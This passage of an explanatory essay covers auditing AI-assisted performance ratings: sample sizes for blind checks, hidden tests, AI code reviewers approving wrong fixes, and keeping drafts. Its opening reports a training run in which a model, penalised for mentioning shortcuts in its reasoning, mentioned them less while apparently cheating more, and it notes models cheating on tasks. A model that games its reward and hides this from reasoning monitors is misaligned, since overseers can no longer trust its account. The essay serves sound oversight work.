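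Anyone monitoring this model by reading its reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour apparently got worse. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions in the first run. This was one small run, separate from any model Google released, and signs of a shortcut in a solution do not prove that the model took one. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

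An employer could make the same mistake. If the insurer marks analysts down for writing "I did not check the invoice" in a file, they will write it less often but may not check any more invoices than before.

However, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A decline like this is most reassuring when testers check the work itself for cheating instead of relying on the model's account of it.

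### How many ratings should people check?

An employer can test a rating tool by having people rate a random sample of employees from the original evidence, without seeing the tool's draft or its rating. Random selection matters because managers would otherwise send in the cases they already doubt, and mistakes they didn't suspect would go unchecked. Hiding the tool's rating keeps the raters from deferring to it.

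Suppose the tool makes a serious factual error, such as ignoring a period of leave, in a share p of its ratings. The chance that a sample of n ratings contains at least one such error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5% of ratings contain an error, a sample of 10 has a 40% chance of including at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, the company needs to sample 59 ratings, because the chance that all 59 are free of errors is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. The sample must be much larger if errors are rarer or checkers are careless. The last column assumes that checkers notice only 30% of errors, as the managers did in the earlier example when they caught 6 of 20 planted errors.

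| Share of ratings with an error | Sample needed if checkers notice every error | Sample needed if they notice 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 99 |
| 5% | 59 | 199 |
| 2% | 149 | 498 |
| 1% | 299 | 998 |

If a blind rating takes an hour, the company needs 59 hours to check for a 5% error rate. Checking for a 1% rate takes 299 hours, more than one manager spends on evaluation in a year. A large employer can manage that, but a firm with 80 staff can't reach 299 ratings even by checking everyone.

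Finding no errors in a sample of 59 ratings doesn't show that the tool is free of errors. A tool that gets 1% of ratings wrong would pass this test 55% of the time. Even a sample of 150 doesn't measure the error rate precisely. Yang and colleagues checked 150 of their own labels for missed AI authorship and found three mistakes, or 2%. By a standard calculation, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 5.7%.

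The company can save a lot of work if it knows where errors are likely. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 employees took long leave and the tool misjudged all of them. The overall error rate is 2%, and a random sample of 59 employees has about a 30% chance of including none of them. If the company also checks three employees who took leave, it will find the fault. It still needs the random sample to find faults nobody anticipated.

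Checkers will also disagree with the tool about matters of opinion, and these disagreements are much harder to interpret. Two supervisors who know the same employee often give different ratings, so a 3 from the checker and a 4 from the tool may not mean that either is wrong. The company could have two people rate each case and see whether the tool differs from them more than they differ from each other, though this doubles the cost of checking. It should also look for disagreements that consistently run in one direction, such as lower ratings from the tool for part-time staff. Blind rating can't reveal a bias that the checkers share with the tool, or work that the file doesn't record.

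### Outcomes outside the score

Later events can expose errors that every reviewer missed. When investigators discover that the invoice the analyst refused to pay was forged, they gain evidence about her judgement that she couldn't have included in her self-assessment.

Software developers can create such outcomes with tests that the programmer never sees. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, studied bug fixes that AI agents had written and that had passed a public benchmark's tests. By their count, a stricter set of tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 such fixes. They then had three Claude models each review 90 fixes to Django, a tool for building websites, at three levels of effort. Of these fixes, 55 were wrong, most of them according to the stricter tests. Every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong fixes at every level of effort, though the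 models rejected few correct ones (27 in 315 reviews).

AI review can still be a worthwhile first filter. Reviews by the most expensive model cost about nine cents on average, and at its highest level of effort that model caught 55% of the wrong fixes. But a team that judged its code only by the reviewers' approvals would have thought it much better than it was.

The stricter tests are also imperfect. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, they may have checked for something that was not in the original bug report. Workplace outcomes have a similar weakness. At Alibaba, whether a customer came back with the same problem depended partly on the company's refund rules, which the agent couldn't change.

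Good outcome data is also slow or expensive to obtain. Someone has to write the stricter tests, or wait until the summer to learn about an invoice from October. An outcome becomes easier to game once it counts towards the score, so evaluators should keep some outcomes out of the score and use them only for checking. If developers train a model on their hidden tests, they will need new ones.

### Retiring measures and keeping drafts

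An employer can use these outcomes to decide when to retire a measure. Each year, it could check whether employees with high scores still do better on an outcome that isn't part of the score. On Freelancer.com, such a check would have shown that well-tailored proposals no longer indicated which freelancers finished jobs well. If the relationship disappears, the employer should drop the measure or at least stop tying pay to it. Lowering a target may not be enough, since some padding continued at the Chinese company after it halved its query quota.

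Retiring a measure makes this year's ratings hard to compare with last year's, and it can be unfair to someone who spent months working towards the old target. It also comes too late for employees who lost bonuses to people who gamed the measure. In AI training, dropping a faulty score doesn't undo what the model has already learned from it. Developers may have to return to an earlier version of the model and repeat the training, which can be expensive.

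An employer can investigate an AI-assisted evaluation later only if it has kept the prompt, the sources and the model's unedited draft. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that public records on GitHub rarely show which model wrote or reviewed a change. It recommends recording this and the extent of human involvement, so that people can distinguish an independent review from an automatic one by the product that wrote the change.

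Storing the drafts costs very little, but they contain sensitive information about employees, so the company has to protect them and limit who may read them. A log also can't show whether a manager read a draft that he left unchanged. If HR starts to penalise managers for the edits it finds in the log, they may rewrite the drafts in another program and paste in the result. The log would then look clean but be of little use to an auditor.
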